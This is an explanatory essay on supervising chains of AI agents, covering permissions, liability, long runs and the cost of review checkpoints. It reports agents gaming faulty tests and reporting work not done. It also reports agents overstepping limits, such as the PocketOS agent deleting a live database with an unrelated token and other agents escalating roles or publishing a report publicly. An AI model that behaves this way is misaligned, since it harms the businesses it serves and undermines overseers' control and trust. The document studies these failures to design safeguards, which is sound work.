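The manager authorised one purchase of up to £3,000. If the purchasing agent holds a company card with a £20,000 limit, the £3,000 limit is recorded only in a note, and an agent can leave it out when handing over the work.

The standard remedy is to give each agent no wider permission than the one before it. The last agent in the chain then can't do anything the first was not allowed to do, even if the instructions changed along the way, so the manager has to judge only the first grant of permission. If even one handoff can widen a permission, the first grant limits very little, because an agent that isn't allowed to spend money can ask one that is to spend it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with valid credentials misuses them on behalf of someone who has none.

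The chair purchase, as first set up, breaks the rule. The search agent has no permission to spend, yet its note triggers a payment. Because it also reads strangers' websites, a false claim on a supplier's page could lead the company to make a payment. A safer orchestrator would let the search agent only read, check what it found, and then give the purchasing agent permission for one order of up to £3,000, expiring that evening. The card should enforce the limit so that it holds even if the note omits it.

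Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to limit both what an agent can access and what it can do there, for example allowing it to read certain rows of a database but not change them. They also propose separate permissions for granting access to others, since an agent that uses a tool well may be a poor judge of who else should have it. If an agent starts behaving suspiciously, they want the system to cancel its permissions and any that were passed on from it down the chain.

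Narrowing each agent's permissions is not enough to protect a resource that can be used up, such as money. An orchestrator with £3,000 to spend could give three agents £3,000 each. No single agent would have more than the orchestrator had, but £9,000 would be at risk. Repeated orders can cause the same problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with a limit of 50,000 rupees per order. The agent misreads its options and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, each within the limit. Budgets therefore have to cap total spending and be divided among the agents.

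The rule also does nothing for intent. Twenty non-returnable chairs at £2,840 are within the purchasing agent's permission.

### Rules that exist only as instructions

Some limits can't be enforced through permissions. A company can stop a coding agent from making purchases by not giving it a payment card, but an agent that can write code can also write dishonest code. The company has to rely on an instruction to be honest, and agents that work together may see one another break it.

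Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how quickly agents start breaking such a rule. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 preregistered experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. When agents built on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated.

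Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid found that a single sentence, rather than teamwork, caused this. The sentence told teams that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not given it.

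Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Agents seem to treat an "accepted" label as permission, and many gave it as their reason. But the record also shows how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass, and agents can still see that method after a cheat is rejected. A checker should therefore keep rejected work out of the record that other agents read. Deleting earlier wrong answers similarly helped the models in the experiments on self-conditioning.

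Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a teammate warned them about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no label, compared with 82% when the cheat was already marked as accepted.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each network and no labels. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and other agents cheated 2% of the time. Where planted honest agents posted warnings, the share of agents cheating after three rounds was 12%.

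One result counts in favour of handoffs. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%, so the handoff removed most of the bad habit along with the rest of the context.

These rates depend heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Most of the detailed experiments used one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Every problem contained a test that honest work could not pass, which gave agents a much stronger reason to cheat than a sound test would.

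### Responsibility

When the non-returnable chairs arrive, each agent can point to a part of the job that it did correctly. Several studies suggest that this is a general weakness of teams. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of agents behaved less ethically than single agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes from real incidents that systems made of safe parts are often unsafe.

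Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one of their tasks, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers scored the program on 100 more, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000. No program could meet both, because at that average cost it could treat only 14 of the 100 patients and would miss at least half of the cases.

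In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager agent divided it into eight pieces and gave each to a coding agent, and the coding agents couldn't message one another. Every agent in a team used the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with two less capable models. On another task, though, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

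The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists found in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. An agent that builds one piece may never run the finished program on real data, so it never sees the patients that the program misses. An agent that does see them may decide that they fall outside its assignment. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system and more likely to ignore the problems they found, explain them away or leave them to others. This behavior is hard to train away because people usually want an agent to keep to its assignment.

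Srinivasan and colleagues tried many remedies on the sepsis task, and most of the obvious ones failed:

- Having agents review each piece before accepting it did not close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.
- Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close it either.
- Requiring coding agents to report concerns to the project manager was no more effective.
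- A group chat helped partially, with two of the models.

Naming a safety lead worked best. The project manager made one coding agent responsible for the safety of the finished program and let it change any agent's files. This worked with three of the models and unevenly with the other two. When the manager also wrote down safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, teams reliably returned to the safety level of a single agent. The written requirements alone had a small and inconsistent effect.

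The comparison accounts for the possibility that any mention of safety would have helped, because the researchers also tested a single agent after telling it that it was responsible for safety. But they judged the teams against what a single agent would choose when two goals conflict, and a hospital might choose differently. Work in these teams also passed through only one handoff.

The reviewers in this experiment were AI agents, but a person at a checkpoint who approves eight sound pieces one at a time could just as easily fail to notice that the assembled program misses patients.

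A safety lead needs the power to stop the problems it is responsible for noticing. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, 100 agents worked on mathematical problems and shared a library that automatically stored every accepted proof. Fraudulent proofs got into the library and other agents picked them up, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. About 24% of the agents objected, the technology site tbreak reported. They audited the fakes, warned others and filed complaints, but had no tools to stop the cheating. In one run, the agents cleared their last 34 problems in 27 minutes.

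### Who answers for the damage

Being responsible also means paying when something goes wrong. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should follow the contracts in a chain. If the search agent's mistake costs the office money, the office claims from whoever runs the orchestrator, who then claims from whoever runs the search agent. Each agent also checks the work of the agent below it and passes up a signed statement of the result. The manager therefore relies on the orchestrator's check of the search agent and the search agent's check of the purchasing agent.

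Since nobody can expect the manager to follow all that, they propose "liability firebreaks", fixed points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or halt and ask the person for fresh authority. An agent that accepts liability has no right to pass the user's claim along to a subcontractor. The firebreaks should be stricter for tasks that are harder to reverse.

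In the chair purchase, the natural place to pause for approval is just before payment. Whoever runs the purchasing agent could promise a refund if the chairs don't meet all of the manager's conditions. Without that promise, the agent would have to stop and ask the manager, and it should mention that the chairs are non-returnable. The manager could then restore the condition that the search agent dropped.

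The framework is a proposal and has practical difficulties. An agent can't be sued, so a company has to take responsibility for its work, and companies will probably accept open-ended liability only for tasks whose risks they can estimate. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could put down a deposit before starting work, which could compensate for a bad order of chairs but wouldn't restore a deleted database. The law may not be ready either. Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website that the liability rules now under development assume a single agent, while real chains often combine agents from different companies.

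Dividing the blame by formula is no easier. In *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, Sun (2026) proposes allocating it according to how much authority each agent passes on. If the orchestrator and the search agent each pass on 90% of their authority, the purchasing agent bears 81% of the accountability, and the search agent bears only 9% even though it dropped the condition. The remaining 10% is unassigned.

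Stopping to ask a person can create a "moral crumple zone", which Tomašev and colleagues warn against. The person has no real control over the outcome and is there mainly to absorb the blame. If the request for new authority leaves out the terms of return, a manager who approves it takes back the liability without knowing what is wrong with the order.

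## How long agent runs have turned out

Some very long runs have succeeded, most clearly in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, a 129-page argument that took months to verify. In August 2026, dozens of agents built on Claude rewrote the proof in a form that a computer can check. The work took eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, and the final proof uses 29,511 intermediate theorems.

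People wrote one line of the proof, the statement of the goal. They also sent occasional comments on priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's proof and adapted 106 files from earlier projects, so they didn't have to invent the argument. But they wrote the 29,511 statements themselves, divided them up and proved them.

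If nothing had checked the agents' work, they would have had no realistic chance of getting all 29,511 theorems right. Even if each theorem had a 99.9% chance of being right, the odds would have been about one in seven trillion.

### What the proof checker guaranteed

The agents wrote in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. So when an agent's proof contained a mistake, Lean rejected it and the agent had to try again.

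Lean can't stop agents from wasting time on a false statement. The agents split up the work by posting statements that still needed proofs, and they planned later parts of the argument around these unproved statements. If one was false, the agents could never prove it and would have to change anything they had planned around it. So before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early.

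The agents corrected one another's plans as well. On the third day, one agent told another that it was wrong about the coefficients of certain functions. The second agent checked, agreed and dropped its planned approach. Another agent had estimated that a lemma (a small supporting theorem) would take a few days, but on the fourth day a different agent found that it depended on a result for which the project's estimate was months.

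All these agents were Claude, so they probably had some correlated errors. That mattered less than in most chains. If every agent had treated a false statement as true, they would have lost time trying to prove it, but Lean would not have accepted it as part of the proof.

Lean guarantees that the conclusion follows from its three standard axioms. It can't check whether the conclusion is the theorem people had in mind, and agents could in principle prove something weaker and give it the same name. A separate program therefore compared the final statement with the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs, and confirmed that they matched. The chair purchase has no such check on intent. A program could do the check here because people had written down exactly what they wanted in a language with fixed meanings.

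Even with Lean, the first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The later run used Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University. It kept a map of every statement and its dependencies, so an agent starting work could see what still needed a proof. It also stored a plain-language description of each statement, so agents could find and reuse existing results. Lean's checking hadn't kept the earlier attempts organised, but it had kept their results usable, and they supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof.

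The guarantee covers little beyond the proof's correctness. The proof is 13 million lines long, mostly machine-written, and not yet in a form suitable for Mathlib. Producing it took about six billion output tokens. Because it came after several failures, it shows that such a run can succeed but doesn't establish the success rate.

### A compiler with a weaker verifier

Most software has no equivalent of Lean and relies on tests, which check only the cases somebody thought to include. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents, using tests to check their work, spent two weeks on a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents had no orchestrator. Each chose a task, claimed it by leaving a file in a shared folder, and was replaced by a fresh agent when it finished.

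Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing just under $20,000, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler. It can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried. But it can't build every project, and the code it produces is less efficient than what GCC, an established compiler, produces with all its optimisations switched off. For one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, the agents couldn't get the compiler's output small enough, so it calls GCC instead.

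Carlini, who works at Anthropic, spent most of his effort on the tests. He writes that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. He added stricter automatic tests but couldn't get the agents to fix several of the remaining defects.

The Linux build also showed that adding agents helps only if the work can be divided among them. All 16 agents kept hitting the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the files and leaving a random few to the new compiler, so that each agent worked on different bugs. This method depended on having a finished compiler to compare against, and a new kind of product has no such equivalent.

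### Twenty edits to the same document

Much office work has no verifier except a person who may or may not read the result. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests what happens to a document when a model edits it repeatedly and nobody checks it between edits.

In such a test, it is hard to know what the right answer looks like after many edits, so the three Microsoft researchers paired every edit with its reverse. In one example, the model splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one list in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference is damage. The test chains ten of these round trips, making 20 edits, and each edit starts in a fresh session with the output of the previous one. A program compares the content of the final document with the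 original, ignoring harmless changes such as writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g.

The test covers 52 fields, from accounting to music notation, with real documents of a few thousand tokens each. Across 19 models, an average of half the content was damaged or missing after 20 edits. The three best models lost about a quarter:

| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | Content intact after 20 edits | Expected after 20 if each round trip did equal damage | Runs with at least one large loss |
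|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% | 55% |

The fourth column applies the simple compounding formula to each model's first round trip. All three models did better than the formula predicts, so damage kept building up, but more slowly over time. A mix of easy and hard documents would produce this pattern, as it does with METR's tasks. The researchers also reused edits to fill out the ten round trips, which may have helped the models. When they extended the test to 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell below 60% with no sign of levelling off.

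The damage was also uneven. Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of it came from drops of at least ten percentage points in a single round trip. Between these drops, the models often returned the document nearly perfect. Someone who spot-checked a few edits could easily see only clean ones and conclude that the rest needed no checking. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly left it in place but wrong, which is probably also harder to notice.

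Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models returning it essentially intact. A likely reason, which the paper also suggests, is that developers can train models most effectively on work that a program can mark. Testing the code can't explain the result, since the main experiment gave the models no tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

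Four of the models scored about six points lower on average when given basic tools for reading and writing files and running code. Results were also worse on longer documents. With GPT 5.4, documents of 1,000 tokens ended 91% intact, compared with 60% for documents of 10,000 tokens.

The paper drew enough attention that the researchers published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the test as a stress test and diagnostic tool that did not measure whether the models completed a user's task or whether users were satisfied. It adds that the tool set-up was simple and that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking results between steps. These points are fair, and most of them were in the paper. The main finding still holds for the situation the researchers tested, in which a person hands over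 a document and no one checks the work between edits.

The models were also improving quickly. The tested version of GPT-4o, 16 months older than the tested version of GPT 5.4, kept only 15% of the content. Models newer than those tested are now available and may well do better.

### How long a task can agents finish?

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier.

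Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can run for 12 hours or be trusted with a day's work.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff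 considered none of the tests useful.

OpenAI tracks the jobs its own researchers give to agents, which are closer to ordinary work, and counts a job as a success if the agent finishes it without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models, but failed 75% of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models.

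OpenAI defined success more loosely in an earlier report, from September. The Rundown AI noted that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in, and the charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give to agents. It will understate progress if they assign harder tasks as agents improve, and overstate what agents can do if they assign only tasks they expect to work.

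The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses a stricter standard. Agents attempt real freelance projects, and an attempt succeeds only if the result is at least as good as a human professional's. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work and found that none did them as well as Epoch expects of an employee.

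These measures can give very different results for similar models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times as long as the lengths OpenAI found inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that real work is much messier than benchmarks, which probably explains part of the gap. But the estimates were extrapolated from models' scores on a general index of capability, not measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

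OpenAI's figure is probably the most useful of these for deciding whether to leave an agent alone, because it counts a task as failed if a person helped. But a failed task in any of these measures may have done no harm beyond wasting time.

### What users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used an AI model to find descriptions of agents behaving in ways their users hadn't expected. The model identified 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts.

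The most common complaint, at 15% of the failures, was that an agent kept running without making progress. In another 13%, the agent ignored an explicit instruction. In about 12% it departed from the expected plan, and in 10% it reported work it had not done. In 4%, it took a serious step without asking first. Only 1% were complaints that an agent asked too often.

These percentages are shares of complaints, so they can't show how often agents fail. That would require knowing how many runs went well, and few people post about those. About 2.7% of the posts (4,367 of 163,487) describe a failure, but that is not a failure rate for runs. The model that sorted the posts was set to avoid false alarms, and it missed about a third of the failures that people found in a sample. The researchers also left out cases in which an agent wasn't able to do the job, which are the main cases METR and OpenAI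 count.

The complaints also don't show which failures are most common. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, giving each of them short scenarios for five of the 23 types of failure and asking whether they had experienced anything similar. The resulting ranking had almost no relationship to the ranking on Reddit. Users' memories were just as poor a guide. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, yet none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure.

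The survey also has limits as an estimate of how often failures happen. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, nearly half of the participants were software engineers, and all of them used agents often. Participants reported only whether a failure had ever happened to them, so someone whose agent exposed private data once in a thousand runs would give the same answer as someone whose agent did it every week.

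Survey participants rated the most serious types of failure, such as bypassing a security control, as the hardest to notice. These ratings are perceptions, and people who had experienced a failure tended to rate it as less serious and easier to notice than those who had only imagined it. But if the ratings are even roughly right, the complaints are a poor guide to the failures a checkpoint most needs to catch. An agent that repeats the same steps all night is easy to notice, but one that has disabled a safeguard may draw no complaints because nobody has noticed.

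### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The best-known harmful agent run of 2026 was a short, routine job at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In April, its founder, Jeremy Crane, had a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 do the job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent found that its login details didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

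To do so, it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one "in a file completely unrelated to the task", according to Crane, who is quoted in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026). The token worked for everything in the account. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the volume that held the company's live database. The backups appeared to be gone as well.

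The agent harmed PocketOS, a small business, and its customers, who lost access to their reservations in a disruption that lasted 30 hours. The data was recovered, although early reports described the loss as permanent. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and its staff restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to the account both gave Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware.

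Crane and Railway disagreed about who was at fault. Crane complained that nothing had asked for confirmation before destroying live data, while Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, concedes that although the company offered narrower tokens, its website didn't make clear which one to choose, and the easiest route produced one with more access than the job needed. People who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to change their mind, but there was no such delay when a program sent the same request directly.

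Crane had also given the agent explicit safety rules, but they were only instructions, and nothing in the token enforced them. When he confronted the agent afterwards, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't verified this, though a model's later explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause.

### Three actions that an automated check stopped

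Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that could have gone just as badly inside the company. Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a model that reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. In a trial by Anthropic, it caught dangerous commands far more often than people did.

- An agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive. The upload failed, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
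- In a long-running session, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units of software running on a cluster of computers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs using hundreds of AI chips.
- An agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing information tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account.

In each case, the agent then found a safer method or asked the user. Anthropic chose these examples for an article promoting the feature, and the article gives no count of the harmful actions inside the company that the check failed to block. The examples still show the kind of mistake a capable agent makes when it has access to something valuable.

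Two of the four cases, the PocketOS deletion and the public report, began with a minor obstacle. In each, the agent couldn't do the job in the obvious way, so it found another that its user would never have chosen. A person with the same login problem might have asked a colleague.

### Length, permissions or irreversibility?

The length of the run explains little about the PocketOS incident. A single agent was doing a routine job with no handoffs, and the harmful request took seconds. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked for eleven days, and most of their mistakes could at worst waste time and tokens. Carlini's compiler agents ran for two weeks without asking anyone for approval. One accidentally shut down the program that was keeping it running, but it stopped only itself because it was in a container, a sealed-off part of the machine.

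Length does matter once an agent has dangerous access, because every action is another chance to misuse it. Suppose an agent that can delete a live database does so by mistake once in every 10,000 actions. The chance of a deletion is 0.5% over a run of 50 actions and 39% over a run of 5,000. If its access token doesn't work on the live database, the chance is zero for both runs. A long session may also have made the agent in the second blocked action more likely to lose track of what it was shutting down, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

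Permissions better explain whether harm was possible at all. A token limited to the staging environment would have made the PocketOS deletion fail, however badly the agent had reasoned. The agent with the 2,000 pods could attempt the shutdown only because its commands reached that many machines. In the billing request, assigning the wrong role would have destroyed nothing by itself, but it would have increased the damage any later mistake could do.

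The harm became as bad as it did because the actions were irreversible. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to requests from programs, so if an agent made the same mistake today, its user could cancel the deletion. A similar delay can't protect a confidential report, because taking it off a public website doesn't remove the copies that people have already made.

Four cases can't show how much each factor contributes in general, especially since all four are known because they were dramatic. But they suggest considering what an agent can access and which of its actions can't be undone before considering how many steps it takes.

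An approval prompt might have saved PocketOS, as Crane argued, but only if it had shown that the volume held the live database. The agent's request identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, and even the volume's name would not have helped much, because the staging and live volumes had the same name. A person shown only the request would have had to look up the volume to learn that approving it would delete the live database.

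## How many checkpoints, and where?

A checkpoint is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs. For the chair purchase, let b be the chance that the order is bad and D the damage a bad order does. A reviewer with catch rate c then prevents b × c × D of harm on average. Against that, each review takes time, which costs R. The reviewer also wrongly rejects a share f of the good orders, and each false stop costs F because somebody has to redo the work. The checkpoint pays for itself when:

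b × c × D > R + (1 − b) × f × F

Suppose 5% of orders are bad and a bad one wastes the full £2,840. The manager catches 70% of bad orders and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. Each review costs £5 of the manager's time, and each wrongly rejected order costs £40 in repeated work. The checkpoint then prevents £99.40 of expected harm per order and costs £6.90. It would break even if the manager caught only about 5% of bad orders, although nearly all of the risk would then remain. Even a careless check can therefore be worth its cost when mistakes are expensive.

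Now suppose the manager also has to approve every web page that the search agent reads. If the agent misreads 2% of pages and a misreading does £1 of damage on average, a check prevents 1.4p of harm. At 30 seconds a page and £30 an hour, each check costs 25p. Over 300 pages, the manager would spend two and a half hours, worth £75, to prevent £4.20 of harm.

Those 300 clicks could also tire the manager and make the payment check less reliable. If the catch rate at payment fell from 70% to 20%, the expected harm from the order would rise by £71. Any estimate of a new checkpoint's value therefore has to include the attention it takes away from existing ones.

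### Where to put the check

The best place for a review is usually after the last step where a serious error can enter and before the first step that nobody can undo, because a review can't catch later errors or prevent harm that has already happened. For the chairs, that is just before payment. If the manager reviews only the search agent's choice, the purchasing agent can still pick the non-returnable version, and a review after the chairs arrive is too late to stop the payment.

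Long jobs may also justify an early check on the plan, because a bad plan wastes all the work that follows from it. In more than half of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a plan or policy was at fault. People also seem more willing to object to plans than to permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. People may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, but the 39% figure suggests that they are reading the plans.

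When errors waste work but do no lasting harm, the best time between reviews balances the cost of reviewing against the cost of spoiled work. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance per step of making an error that spoils all later work, each spoiled step costs £1, and a review costs £5 and always finds the error. With a review every m steps, an error spoils m/2 steps on average. The total cost per step is 5/m for reviewing plus 0.001 × m/2 for spoiled work, which is lowest when m is 100. In general, the best interval is √(2R/(ew)) steps, where R is the cost of a review, e is the error rate per step and w is the cost of a spoiled step, so an agent that makes a quarter as many errors needs half as many reviews.

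A poor reviewer should look more often, which supports the case for more checkpoints. If each review catches only 15% of the errors present, the best interval falls from 100 steps to about 28. But the total cost also rises to 3.5 times as much, and the calculation assumes that the extra reviews don't lower the catch rate further. It also doesn't apply to irreversible actions, where a reviewer gets only one chance.

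### Reviewers in series

A second reviewer can catch only what the first one let through. If each reviewer independently catches a share c of bad actions, n reviewers in series catch 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ of them. Two reviewers who each catch 70% together catch 91%. People in Anthropic's experiment caught close to 15%. Five reviewers at that rate together catch 56%, which is less than one attentive reviewer who catches 70%.

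False stops add up in the same way. If each of the five reviewers wrongly rejects 5% of good work, only 77% of it gets past all five (0.95⁵). Matching the 91% would take fifteen such reviewers, and they would let through only 46% of good work. People who approve by reflex may make fewer false stops. If they reject 3% of everything, as Claude Code's users do with permission requests, about 86% of good work would get past five of them.

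When bad actions are rare, most of the actions that reviewers stop are good ones. Suppose one action in a hundred is bad, and each of five reviewers catches 15% of bad actions and wrongly stops 5% of good ones. Together they stop about 40 good actions for every bad one. People whose good work is repeatedly stopped have a strong reason to look for a way around the reviewers.

For the chairs, a second reviewer as good as the manager would prevent a further £30 of expected harm, a third £9 and a fourth less than £3. Each reviewer costs about £6, so on these figures the office should stop at three reviewers.

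That assumes the reviewers make independent mistakes. If each misses a share m of bad orders and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both miss m² + ρm(1 − m) of them. For two reviewers with 70% catch rates:

| Correlation between their errors | Bad orders that the pair catches | Harm that the second reviewer prevents, per order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | £29.82 |
| 0.5 | 80.5% | £14.91 |
| 0.8 | 74% | £5.96 |
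| 1 | 70% | £0 |

The gain from the second reviewer shrinks in proportion to the correlation, and at 0.8 it no longer covers the cost.

Larger groups have the same problem. Suppose the approval screen hides the fault in half of all bad orders, and each reviewer catches 30% of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 15% of all bad orders, but five together now catch 42% instead of 56%, and even a hundred could not catch more than half. The office would gain more by showing a second reviewer the supplier's own page than by asking another person to look at the same screen.

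### Must everyone approve, or is one enough?

The economists Sah and Stiglitz studied this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which treats an organisation as a group of fallible people who sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. The paper compares hierarchies, where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with polyarchies, where it goes ahead as soon as any one person approves it.

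A chain of required approvals is a hierarchy. Compared with a single reviewer, it accepts fewer bad projects and rejects more good ones, and a polyarchy does the reverse. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees and the cost of evaluating each project. If every reviewer has the manager's error rates and their errors are independent, the results for the chairs are:

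| Who has to approve | Bad orders stopped | Good orders approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 95% |
| Both of two (hierarchy) | 91% | 90% |
| Either of two (polyarchy) | 49% | 99.8% |
| Two of three (committee) | 78% | 99% |
| All three (hierarchy) | 97% | 86% |

The committee does better than a single reviewer on both counts, because one person's mistake can't decide the outcome alone. But all three members have to review every order. In a hierarchy, the second reviewer sees only what the first approved, so it takes fewer reviews than a committee that requires unanimity, although both reach the same decisions.

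The best arrangement depends partly on the expected damage from bad actions divided by the expected value of good ones. Sah and Stiglitz use this ratio, which in the terms used here is bD/((1 − b)F). Any scrutiny does more harm than good when the ratio is close to zero, but more scrutiny is worthwhile when it is large. Ignoring the cost of reviewing, a two-person hierarchy beats a two-person polyarchy for the chairs whenever the ratio is above about 0.23. With the figures above, the ratio is 3.7, so both reviewers should have to approve.

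In the 1988 model, reviewers are equally able and tell one another only whether they approve. An office could improve on that by having the first reviewer add "I haven't checked the returns policy". Each person's error rates in the model also stay the same whatever the arrangement, but a reviewer who knows that someone else will check the order may look less carefully.

### When errors spread

Reviewing an action can do more good than preventing the damage from that action alone, because an uncaught error can cause others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has a simple model of this. If a share a of an agent's actions goes unreviewed, the cost per action is:

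r(1 − a) + ha(1 + sa)

Here r is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and s measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review every action when h is greater than r and none otherwise. If they do spread and h is less than r, the best share to leave unreviewed is (r − h)/(2sh), capped at 100%. With s at 1.5, that share is 78% when h is 30% of r and 8% when h is 80% of r.

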